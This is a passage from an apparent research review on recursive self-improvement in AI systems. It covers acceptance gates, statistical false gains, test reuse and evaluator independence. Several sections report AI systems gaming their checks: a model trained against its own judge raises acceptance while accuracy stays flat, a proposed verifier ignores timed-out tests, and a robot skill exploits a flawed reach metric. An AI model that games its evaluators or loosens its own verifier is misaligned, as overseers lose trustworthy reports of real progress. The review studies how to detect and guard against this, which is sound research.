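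*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines the same coefficient over the course of learning instead of per unit of compute. The coefficient is positive when the agent is improving on the battery, near zero when it has plateaued, and negative when it is getting worse. The choice of unit can change the conclusion, because a company that doubles its number of computers may see faster gains per month with no change in the gain per processor-hour.

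Chojecki also derives a condition, the Variance Inequality, under which the expected change in F is positive. Each update moves the parameters a small distance in a direction that the system estimates from a limited batch of attempts. The update helps to the extent that the internal score agrees with the external one. Noise in the attempts and their scores pushes the parameters in unhelpful directions, which does more damage when the steps are large or when F curves sharply. The update helps on average if the agreement is strong enough to outweigh the noise.

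This gives a reason why some loops stall. In Go, the rules determine the result of every game without error, so a program can learn a great deal by playing itself. When a language model grades its own answers, its grades may be about as noisy as the answers, and Chojecki argues that self-correction then typically fails to produce sustained gains. The recommended remedy is a stronger verifier, such as one that runs the code. However, even a good verifier's agreement with the external score can decline as the system optimises against it.

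The mathematics models improvement as a smooth flow through parameter space. This fits training, which consists of many small steps, better than it fits harness edits, where changing one line can break the whole agent.

More importantly, κ is a test of the improver only when researchers estimate it for two improvers that start from the same system. Chojecki calls sustained positive κ "ignition", a word that Srikanth and colleagues at Weco use for a discovered agent taking over the outer loop. But a fixed improver can have a positive κ for a long time. The trend in κ doesn't show whether the improver is getting better either. If every round in the earlier table used the same resources, κ fell both in the fixed run, which gained 6, 2 and 1 points, and in the changing run, which gained 6, 4 and 3, even though the improver got better in the changing run.

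### The Gödel machine

Both frameworks allow a system to try a change and judge it by the results. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) instead requires a proof in advance. The machine contains a formal description of itself and its environment, and a utility function that defines what it should achieve. While one part of the program works on its task, another searches for proofs. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would raise expected utility, the machine carries out the rewrite. It may replace any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

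In the three-level notation, a better improver needed its own inequality, and a better improver of improvers would need another. The Gödel machine avoids this regress because expected utility already includes all the consequences of a rewrite, including its effect on later rewrites. Zhang and colleagues describe all the higher levels as collapsing into one once the machine has proved its target theorem. A change that made the agent slightly faster today but much worse at finding future improvements would lower expected utility, so the machine could not prove it useful.

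The proofs are hard to find. For the coding agent, the machine would need formal premises about which bugs users will report and how other people's software behaves, and would then have to prove that adding one instruction to a prompt will help. Zhang and colleagues find that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical approximations and tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after the Gödel machine but relies on external benchmarks.

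### Why no test can be right about every change

A loop without proofs still needs a way to decide which changes to keep, such as an automated gate that takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q and accepts or rejects the change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such gate can be right about every pair of programs.

The gate is a function V(p, q), which equals 1 if the gate accepts replacing program p with q and 0 if it rejects. It must be "total computable", meaning a program that always stops and gives an answer. J(p) is the true quality of p. For simplicity, the proof sets J(p) to 1 if p eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and to 0 otherwise. The replacement q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

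The proof builds a program whose output makes the gate's decision wrong. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Let q be the program that runs the gate on (p, q), outputs 0 if the gate accepts, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the gate is not complete. Since the gate always either accepts or rejects, it cannot be both sound and complete.

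The program q has to pass its own code to the gate, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. The theorem says that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Here the transformation takes a program e and returns one that runs the gate on (p, e) and does the opposite of the verdict. By the theorem, there is therefore a q that runs the gate on (p, q) and does the opposite of the verdict.

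Although this definition of quality is crude, the argument works for any J that depends only on what a program does, as long as two programs have different scores. J could be a success rate on a benchmark, or the quality of the systems that a program produces when used as an improver. The limit therefore applies to tests for better improvers as well as to tests for better products.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs do. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general. The newer paper adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, computer-checked proofs of its three main theorems, and an examination of several ways in which someone might try to escape the result:

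- **Searching instead of judging.** The gate might only have to find one improvement among a series of proposals, without judging them all. This fails too, even if the gate can read the code that generates the proposals. That code can offer one candidate that is good only if the gate does not choose it, and fill the rest of the series with copies of p.
- **Randomness.** A gate that flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every pair cannot exist either. A slower program could work through every possible sequence of coin flips and take the more likely verdict, which would make it a perfect gate.
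- **Secrecy.** If the improver cannot see the gate's code, it may be unable to write the program that defeats it. That program still exists, so the gate still has no universal guarantee.
- **Memory.** A gate that changes as it goes along is, at any moment, an ordinary gate in some particular state, and some candidate defeats it in that state.

### Guarantees that remain

A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but it cannot be both sound and complete. The Gödel machine, which accepts only what it can prove, is a much more useful sound gate, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. Suppose a program p is stuck and will run for ever. Replacing it with a program that outputs 1 would be an improvement. To prove that, the gate has to prove that p never outputs 1, and no fixed proof system can do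 this for every program that runs for ever. If one could, searching its proofs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A gate can have both guarantees if it replaces the true score with a bounded score that it can compute. Moser and colleagues limit each test of a program to T steps, the number of proposals to B, and the time spent generating each proposal. The gate runs each of the B proposals for up to T steps and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. Any proposal it returns therefore has a higher bounded score. If all B proposals arrive in time and at least one has a higher bounded score, the gate finds one. The contrary program q no longer prevents this, because it would have to run the entire search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q times out and scores 0.

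However, the bounded score can rise while the true score falls. For example, suppose a program solves all six tasks on a benchmark but takes too long on each, so its bounded score is 0. An update makes it fast on one task but makes it fail on another. The gate accepts the update because the bounded score rises from 0 to 1. After two more updates of the same kind, the bounded score is 3, but the program solves only three tasks instead of six. This can happen even if no program in the chain refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would expose the loss, but how fast such drift can grow when the improver adapts to the test schedule is an open question.

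Another option is to limit the changes themselves. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, does this with an agent that repairs very small programs. Each program combines eight yes-or-no inputs through a tree of seven nodes, and the agent repairs it by setting nodes to AND, OR or XOR. There are only 256 possible input combinations, so the checker tries them all and always determines correctly whether a repair works. The method does not scale far, since each additional input doubles the number of combinations.

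A system might solve more tasks because it searches more efficiently or because it is allowed to change more of itself, and Lu used this setting to separate the two. One version of the agent tried candidate repairs blindly. Another remembered the inputs on which earlier attempts had failed and skipped any candidate that would also fail on them. With permission to change all seven nodes, the blind version needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average and the version with memory needed 10.42, but both could eventually produce the same 2,187 functions. An agent that could change only the four nodes closest to the inputs could produce only 81 functions, however it searched.

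The general result is a containment theorem comparing a system with its successor. Suppose the successor's checker accepts no task on evidence that the old checker would have rejected, and the successor by default uses only evidence that the old system's rules allowed. Then the old system could already solve every task that the successor can solve by default, given the right permitted support. If the successor solves by default a task that the old system could not solve with any permitted support, at least one of the two conditions does not hold.

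This is a useful check on what caused a gain in recursive self-improvement. If someone lets a coding agent edit more files in round five than in round four, it may fix more bugs even though the improver is no better at finding fixes. The agent's search procedures in Lu's experiment were fixed and involved no trained model, so the experiment does not show an improver getting better. Lu treats whether a successor will do better in deployment as a separate question with its own requirements.

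The rule for accepting a successor can also be statistical. Lu gives conditions that limit the chance of wrongly selecting a successor over a whole run, though they don't guarantee a correct decision on every program. A loop that simply keeps whichever change scores highest has no such limit.

### What the theorem means for practical loops

The impossibility theorem proves that every gate fails on at least one pair of programs. It does not establish how common such pairs are or whether any improver would ever produce one, so it does not rule out AI systems that improve themselves or gates that are useful.

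Practical loops also run under the limits that remove the problem. A coding benchmark has a time limit and a finite number of tasks, and each round tests a finite number of proposals. The bounded result is therefore more relevant, but the gate in its proof gets the same score each time it tests a program. Scores for an agent built on a language model can vary, because the agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next.

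The theorem covers only automated gates, because a gate that uses a person's input is not a computable procedure in the sense the proof requires. This leaves open the possibility of basing decisions on something outside the loop, though it doesn't show that people judge changes well.

The argument is more relevant when an improver can learn how its gate behaves. For example, an automated research system may use one model to write papers and another to review them. If the writing model learns to predict what the reviewing model will accept, its proposals begin to depend on the gate, as q does in the proof.

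## When does picking the best-scoring version create a false gain?

The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's ability, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. This effect contributed to the gap in the first example, where the coding agent fixed six more bugs on the practice set but only two more in the audit.

A loop also keeps the lucky score as the one the next proposal has to beat, so the best recorded score can rise but never fall.

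### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen and colleagues calculate how much of a curve's rise this effect alone can produce. Their "null loop" scores a starting system and then a series of proposals, and accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current system. Every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system, so the scores differ only because of noise.

The current system always holds the highest score so far, which means that the loop accepts a proposal only when it sets a new record. The second score has a 1/2 chance of being the higher of two. The third has a 1/3 chance of being the highest of three, and the chance for the i-th score is 1/i. With 99 proposals and the starting system there are 100 scores, so the expected number of accepted changes is

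1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final score is the highest of 100 draws from the same distribution. If the noise is normally distributed, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The starting score is on average equal to the mean, so the expected reported gain is 2.51 standard deviations. If auditors score both systems again, the expected gain is zero.

Suppose the coding agent fixes 40% of bugs in the long run and its score has a standard deviation of 2 points. After 99 useless proposals, the loop will have accepted about four, and the agent's reported score will have risen from 40% to about 45%. The table applies the same formulas to other numbers of proposals.

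| Useless proposals | Expected accepted changes | Expected false gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

On average, half of the 4.2 acceptances come within the first 11 proposals. The curve therefore climbs quickly and then flattens, much like that of a real search that has used up its easy improvements. Dividing the 99 proposals into nine rounds of eleven would reduce the expected acceptances to 2.7, because at most one proposal can be accepted per round, but the expected false gain would still be 5 points.

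Real loops depart from the null loop's assumptions in several ways. The null loop assumes that each version's scoring errors are independent, but real versions are usually scored on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of bugs raises every version's score without giving any of them an advantage, so only noise that differs between versions affects which one wins. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing. Many real proposals are also worse than the current system and need more luck to win, and some loops require a minimum gain, so there are fewer false acceptances. A loop that rescored the current system before every comparison would accept about half of all useless proposals, but its score would not climb, because a new score would replace each lucky one before the next comparison. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the null loop as a reference point, not a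 bound.

Researchers can also measure the false gain directly with a null control. For the coding agent, they could replace each proposal with a rewording that keeps the instructions' meaning, then run the loop as usual. Any gain would then come from selection, with the same noise and acceptance rule as in the real loop. Shuffling the feedback serves the same purpose. Chen and colleagues found null controls in 17 of the 90 studies that called their own loops recursive self-improvement, though when human readers checked a smaller sample, the results suggested that the true number may be higher.

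### Seven accepted changes out of 99

AIDE², Weco's system for rewriting its own research agent, accepted seven of 99 proposals in its main run, which Srikanth and colleagues describe as a sustained trend of improvements. The following comparison with a null loop uses calculations that are not from their paper. A null loop would accept 4.2 changes on average over the same number of proposals. Each proposal adds 1/i × (1 − 1/i) to the variance of the count, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.9. Seven is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and a null loop would accept seven or more changes in about one run in nine. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four changes, bringing the total to 13. Three null loops would accept 12.6 on average, if the further runs were as long as the main one.

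Some of the 99 proposals were too buggy to grade, so fewer than 99 could have won by luck. This makes little difference because the expected count grows slowly with the number of proposals. If 30 had been too buggy (an invented number), the expected count would fall from 4.2 to 3.8.

The timing of the accepted changes favours AIDE² more than their number does. A null loop sets most of its records early and would accept only about 1.3 proposals from step 28 onwards, whereas AIDE² accepted five. However, starting the comparison at step 28 makes AIDE² look better, because it accepted a change at that step.

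The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Selection alone would produce a rise of that size, on average, if the grade had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues reduce the noise by running each task several times, but they warn that one falsely accepted rewrite could still derail the rest of the search. The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement, and the case for AIDE² depends much more on its results on benchmarks not used for selection.

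### Testing the winners again

Scoring the winners a second time is a simple check for the winner's curse. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents had 104 hours to train a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a general assistant. From the second day, the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates on the same tasks. For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, which would be very unlikely if the first score were equally likely to be higher or lower (p = 0.003). The average difference was 0.4 points and the largest was 1.1.

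That is tiny compared with the total gain of about 50 points, but it matters when comparing the agents' model with the assistant released by the base model's developer, which scored 66.4. The agents' best single evaluation was 66.9, but the model they submitted averaged 66.1 over three evaluations. The two models are statistically tied, and reporting the best single score would have made the agents' model look better.

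Luck can also affect what a loop learns. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) tested 49 configurations of a loop in which a detector of faked medical images writes its own notes and image-analysis tools. The best configuration reached 87.0% accuracy. In two more runs with fresh images to learn from, it reached 76.5% and 74.5%. The three runs averaged 79.3%, compared with 79.5% for the detector with no learning.

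The 87.0% system was still better than the original detector, scoring 85.4% on 2,000 other images, compared with 76.5% for the original. But the loop did not reliably produce systems this good. Another configuration, which combined three separate analyses of the detector's errors, did better on average, scoring 84.0% over two runs.

This variation weakens one of the paper's other findings. In an earlier batch of runs, a bug disabled the loop's acceptance test, and the configuration that later reached 87.0% finished at 69.5%. Chen and Feng attribute the entire 17.5-point difference to the acceptance test, but even with the test working, repeated runs of that configuration differed by as much as 12.5 points.

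Chen and Feng also report that accuracy usually peaked early and ended an average of 3.0 points below its best round. Some of that decline is real, since one configuration began to miss many more fakes and never recovered. But a detector that never changed would show the same average gap over 20 rounds if its measured scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to improve a model on six benchmarks by designing its training data. In 23 of the 24 searches, the agent continued after reaching its best score. Of those 23 searches, 18 (78.26%) ended on a lower-scoring attempt and five ended on an attempt that tied the best score. No search could have ended above its best score, so a high percentage would be normal even if later attempts were as good as earlier ones. The percentage also describes the last attempt rather than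 the submitted model, because an agent could go back to an earlier checkpoint.

The benchmark's more encouraging result has the same problem. In 14 of the 24 searches, or 58%, at least one later attempt beat the first. The median search had 4.5 attempts. If just four attempts differed only by luck, at least one later attempt would beat the first 75% of the time, ignoring ties. The 58% is therefore no evidence that agents learned from feedback. Some individual gains are far too large to be luck, though. One agent stayed below 15% on a mathematics benchmark for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%.

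### Reusing the same test set

Repeating an evaluation reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it does not correct for a system that has adapted to the tasks in the test. Suppose 12 of the coding agent's 100 practice bugs involve dates, while only 3% of users' bugs do. An improver that learns from the scores may fill the agent's instructions with advice about dates. The practice score will then rise and stay high however often the loop repeats the test, but users will see much less benefit.

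Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, call this adaptive dependence. They distinguish it from the errors that come from picking the best of several candidates in a round and from testing over many rounds. Standard statistical corrections handle those errors by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, but they assume that nobody used the test set to choose the candidates. A loop that reuses its test set violates that assumption.

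The problem predates self-improving agents, because researchers have long reused public test sets. Two methods from 2015 address it. The reusable holdout, developed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, lets researchers query a test set repeatedly while limiting how much the results reveal about any one item. The Ladder, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, is a competition leaderboard that releases a new score only when an entry is significantly better than the previous best.

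### How REUSE accepts a change

Sun and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, REUSE, in which the improver receives only the identity of the candidate the loop promoted, if any. The improver receives no scores or failed tasks from the test set, so it has to diagnose failures on separate development data.

For pass/fail tasks, REUSE compares each candidate with the current system and counts only the tasks that exactly one of them passes. A candidate that is no better than the current system should win at most half of these tasks on average. REUSE calculates the probability that fair coin flips would produce at least as many wins as the candidate had. The candidate qualifies if that probability is below a threshold. If several candidates qualify, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain.

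The threshold comes from α, the acceptable chance of making any false promotion during the whole run. In round t, with K candidates per round and p earlier promotions, each comparison receives an error budget of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × K × H]

H is the number of decision histories that could have led to this point. The p promotions could have happened in any of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of the K candidates.

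REUSE handles adaptive dependence by counting the possible histories of past decisions. The improver receives only these decisions as information about the test set, so for any given history, the test set has no further influence on the next proposal. REUSE reserves part of the error budget for each possible history, and the parts sum to at most α.

The table shows how demanding this becomes, using numbers calculated from the formula. It assumes eight candidates per round, α = 5%, a test set of 2,000 tasks, and 200 tasks on which the candidate's and the current system's results differ. Half of each δ goes to the test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

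| Rule | Wins needed out of 200 | Net gain needed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 101 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary 5% test | 113 | 1.3 |
| REUSE, round 1 | 123 | 2.3 |
| REUSE, round 50 after three promotions | 154 | 5.4 |

In return, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the population of tasks that the test set represents. REUSE also keeps a running lower bound on the total improvement. The guarantee holds only if the test set played no part in earlier development and scores do not leak to the improver, and it does not cover other kinds of tasks. The main drawback is that REUSE will reject small but real improvements late in a run. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of threshold rules, a similar tightening of the threshold is unavoidable.

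They tested REUSE on a classifier that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the classifier. Every method had 30 runs, and 50,000 separate examples showed whether each promotion was a real improvement. These are some of the results with a reused test set of 2,000 examples:

| Method | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain, in points | Overstatement on the reused test, in points |
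|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Elite, a population-based search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Standard correction for many tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Elite had the highest share of false promotions, at 20.7%, and REUSE had none. The standard correction also avoided false promotions but lost most of the gain. With 10,000 test examples, however, it gained 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

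In this experiment, the less careful rule of taking the best candidate in each round led to 75 false promotions. These made the list of accepted changes unreliable, but the final classifiers were still as good as those from REUSE.

A simpler option is to ignore small differences. *RRSI* (2026), which describes a method for improving agent harnesses, sets a noise band around the current score. An edit whose gain is larger than the band must also justify any increase in cost. Inside the band, the edit needs another advantage, such as using fewer tokens or adding a new component. The method also rejects any candidate that scores more than the band's width below the best result so far, which prevents small losses from adding up to a long decline. Chen and colleagues point out that, unlike REUSE, reducing the noise in each comparison does not control the errors that build up when a loop reuses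 the same data.

### Is the problem smaller in practice?

Researchers have reused some test sets heavily without much harm. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, often found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. They cite a 2026 study of AI research agents for the same point. In their own experiment, too, choosing the best of up to 1,600 proposals overstated the gain by only 0.43 points with 2,000 test examples and 0.15 points with 10,000.

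Whether this applies to other loops depends on the size of the test set and how much the improver can see. A Kaggle competitor usually gets back a single score that covers many examples. The improver in the coding example is tested on only 100 bugs, so its scores are noisier. It also reads the full record of every failure, so it can write an instruction aimed at one bug.

Some loops have shown large gaps. Chen and colleagues describe a video question-answering method whose validation accuracy kept rising while its accuracy on held-out questions did not. A-Evolve-Training used a public leaderboard inside its loop and reached record development scores without improving on its external target. These gaps may have causes other than test reuse, such as a difference between the two sets of tasks. Still, the ImageNet and Kaggle results support expecting only modest inflation when a loop has thousands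 of test items and returns little feedback. They give little reason to trust the score of an agent that studies its failures on the same hundred tasks in every round.

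## What makes an evaluator independent across generations?

Fresh test tasks remove the luck and overfitting that come from selection, but a person or a model still has to grade the answers. Suppose a coding agent's improvement loop uses a language model to judge patches, and researchers then use the same model to grade patches for a hundred new bugs. Their audit will repeat whatever mistakes the model made during development.

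### Independent tasks and an independent grader

Chen and colleagues therefore require a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the loop's own judge, and tasks that the loop has not used for selection. A study that tests the agent on new bugs but keeps the old judge does not meet the grader requirement. Even a flawless checker is not enough if the study reuses the practice bugs, because the agent may have learned those particular bugs.

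To show what a shared error does to an audit, Chen and colleagues split each score into parts. Let u be a system's true quality and b the judge's systematic bias towards that system, such as extra credit for confident explanations. Then:

development score = u + b + noise

audit score = u + λb + noise

The coefficient λ (lambda) is the share of the bias that carries over to the audit grader. It is 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way, and 0 if the audit grader's errors have nothing to do with b. Now subtract the first system's audit score from the final system's. If the audit noise averages zero for every system, it drops out, which leaves

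expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × expected growth in b

Suppose the coding agent's patches fix 40% of bugs at the start and 43% at the end. The judge approves 45% at the start and 60% at the end, so its bias has grown from 5 points to 17. The table shows what three auditors would report (the numbers are invented).

| Audit grader | λ | First system | Final system | Audited gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
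| The loop's own judge | 1 | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| A grader that shares half the bias | 0.5 | 42.5 | 51.5 | 9 |
| A grader with unrelated errors | 0 | 40 | 43 | 3 |

Bias distorts the measured gain only if it grows between versions. A judge that scores every version 5 points too high still gives the right gain. But a loop keeps the changes that its judge scores highly, so the bias tends to grow. If each accepted change adds at least 2 points of bias, six accepted changes add at least 12, and a grader with λ = 0.5 overstates the gain by at least half of that, or 6 points.

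Switching to another company's model does not guarantee a low λ, since models from different families can share a bias. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's. Chen and colleagues suggest a check that runs the code, a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured, or a fixed set of labelled examples.

### Training against a model judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far a judge's verdicts can diverge from the truth. (This Zhou is not the lead author of the robotics survey.) A small Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions, then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the cycle ran twice. A hidden check, not used in training, tested the model's answers to 1,319 other questions against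 the correct numbers.

Over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy hardly changed. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's reward rather than the training method.

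The accuracy was low by design because the model had to answer without reasoning first. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap between judged and actual accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In a single run where the model could reason first, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was 9 points. The risk of overstated accuracy is greatest for systems working near the limit of their ability.

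Zhou also gave the answers to other judges. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, divides each judge's rise by the rise for the model's own judge. This gives a rough estimate of λ on wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise relative to own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family | 57% | 77% | 0.77 |
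| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 48% | 57% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% | 0.45 |

An outside judge reduced the problem but did not remove it, and neither did requiring three judges to agree.

When the prompt told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. The model could solve 93% of these questions itself, but seeing a plausible answer had distorted its verdicts. In another version of this check, the judge solved the question without seeing the answer. Using that version as a training reward prevented the inflation, though accuracy stayed flat. The check needs a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but hurt one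 with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The inflation appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model as both writer and judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found it with other pairs of models. One judge's acceptance rate for held-out answers rose from 57% to 91%, but no pair's average accuracy rose by more than 3.7 points, which is about one standard error on 200 problems.

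That study also found that an audit's result can depend on how the model produces its answers. For two of the models, training raised accuracy by 13 and 23 points when answers were drawn at random from the likely options, but by only 0.4 and 3.5 points when the models always gave their single most likely answer. Training had mostly made them give their usual answer more often. An audit therefore has to fix the sampling method as well as the tasks and the grader.

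A judge's false rejections can do damage too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models picked up a judge's false rejections more strongly than its false acceptances. When researchers rejected 80% of the right answers to one type of question, the trained models' refusal rate on new questions of that type rose by 39 percentage points. An auditor who marks only the answers a model gives would miss this increase.

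### The verifier inside the loop and the evaluator outside it

The judges in these experiments stayed the same during training, but some loops can edit their own judge. Zhou and colleagues use Ver for the part of the improver that decides which changes to keep, and E for the independent evaluator outside the system.

Ver can judge changes to the rest of the improver, but not changes to itself. Suppose the coding agent's verifier requires a patch to pass all of a project's tests, and the improver proposes a new verifier that ignores any test that times out. More patches will pass, so the new verifier will look like a success by its own standard, whether or not it is one. Ignoring timeouts is reasonable if the computer is slow, but not if the patch makes the program run forever. E can determine which verifier is better by scoring the agents the loop keeps under each one.

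Researchers then use E both to choose which verifier survives and to score the finished task system. These uses conflict slightly, because each choice of verifier influences the loop, and by Chen and colleagues' definition the tasks used to make that choice no longer count as an audit. Researchers can avoid this by using some of E's tasks to approve verifiers and reserving the rest for the final score.

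### Scores from different versions of a test

A loop that edits its judge changes what its development score means, a problem Chen and colleagues call criterion drift. A more lenient judge raises the score, as easier practice tests would, and a stricter one can make a real improvement look like a decline.

People cause the same problem when they extend E to cover new tasks. Suppose generation 3 fixes 60 of 100 audit bugs. Researchers then add 50 harder bugs, and generation 4 fixes 66 of the old ones and 12 of the new ones. It scores 52% (78 of 150), which looks worse than generation 3's 60%. Zhou and colleagues allow two remedies. Researchers can run generation 3 on the extended test. If it fixes 6 of the new bugs, it scores 44%, 8 points below generation 4. Or they can compare both generations on a fixed subset of anchor tasks, such as the original 100 bugs, where the score rose from 60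 to 66.

Rescoring covers the new tasks, but it requires a working copy of every earlier generation. That may be impossible if the agent relied on a commercial model that its provider has since changed or withdrawn. Anchor tasks take less work, but they don't measure new abilities and become less useful as scores approach 100%.

### 123 rounds of robot skill discovery

An evaluator can be inaccurate even if the system cannot change it. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a 123-round experiment in which a robot in a simulated kitchen had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, a task of about fifteen steps. Coding agents rewrote the robot's skills and installed outside models, but only people could change the evaluators and tests. Each change had to fix the recorded failure that prompted it. It was then tested against the old version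 on new scenes and on a separate task that the agents never saw. People still had to repair the harness about twice for every change the loop accepted.

The loop accepted changes throughout the run, but the robot never completed the fridge task. Wang traces this partly to the evaluators and tests:

- **A wrong measure of reach.** The evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay inside a sphere around the base of the arm. One skill learned to park the robot exactly at the edge of that sphere, within a millimetre in hundreds of recorded successes, and the arm then could not reach the object.
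- **Acceptance tests that were too weak.** When the old version already had a perfect score on the fresh scenes, the required improvement was zero. The loop accepted about two dozen changes because they fixed failures that the agents had already studied.
- **Noise.** When the old and new versions got different results on a fresh scene, a repeat of the trial failed to reproduce the difference almost half the time.

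Some real improvements to a skill did not help the robot complete tasks, so an accurate test of one skill can be a poor test of the whole robot. In round 118, a better grasp won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, including one from the separate task, yet the next five rounds brought no success on any task. Wang explains that the gain in task success equals the chance of reaching a step, times the gain at that step, times the chance of completing everything after it. Suppose the robot reaches the grasp in 5% of attempts and completes the remaining steps in 10% of cases. Raising the grasp's success rate from 50% to 80% then adds only 0.15 percentage points to task success, or about one success in 670 attempts.

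Task success can also be misleading. On an easier task, placing an object in a sink, most successes were accidents in which the robot let go of the object and it fell in.

People made 113 repairs to the harness, some of which changed what a skill had to do to pass, so the numbers of accepted changes in rounds 20 and 120 are not comparable. The fridge task stayed the same throughout, so its zero successes are the clearest result. But this was a single run with no control group, and Wang changed the agents' model or its settings twice, so the results cannot show how much each fault contributed.

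### The case for letting the evaluator change

A fixed evaluator has a different weakness. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *who evaluates the evaluator* that the quality of the test limits how far an agent can improve. Once every candidate passes, the test no longer identifies the best one. This happened in one of their experiments, where an agent wrote scientific papers for a fixed model reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, although it agreed with human decisions on real papers only 78% of the time.

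The argument also covers work that has no automatic test, such as writing. For such work, a learned judge is the only source of feedback that takes few resources, and a fixed judge may become too weak to evaluate the agent as it improves.

This is a good reason to change the judge that guides the loop, but a weaker reason to let the loop change its audit, because people can add harder audit tasks and rescore earlier generations.

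### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes its judges under an outside check. Each version in its archive contains agents that do the work, evaluators that judge it, and a meta-agent that edits the code of both. The search runs in epochs:

1. During an epoch the evaluators stay frozen, so every score means the same thing.
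2. At a checkpoint, the current evaluator competes with new ones from the search on a fixed set of real examples, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. The winner is the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy, and ties go to the current one.
4. If a new evaluator wins, the system erases every score that the old one gave and gradually collects new ones.

Under a simple statistical model, the evaluator's true accuracy has a 95% probability of exceeding the cautious estimate. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, so it does not replace one that is right on 80 of 100, which gets about 0.73. Erasing the old scores matters because, in a run that kept them, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents. Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, so the amount of rescoring stays proportional to the length of the search.

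Iacob and colleagues compare the results with a similar search whose evaluators stay fixed.

| Task | Measure | Changing evaluators | Fixed evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | Held-out tasks passed | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot, short programming tasks | Held-out tasks passed | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Writing papers | Acceptance by four model reviewers | 38.8% | 21.8% |
| Writing Olympiad proofs | Average mark out of 7 from three model graders | 4.33 | 3.73 |

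The coding results are the best audited, because hidden tests score the patches, but the differences are small: two of 28 held-out tasks on DeepSWE and three of 166 tasks on Polyglot. It is also unclear how much changing the reviewer contributed on DeepSWE, because every earlier reviewer accepted more than 80% of failing patches, and the search had already produced its best coder before the last reviewer took over.

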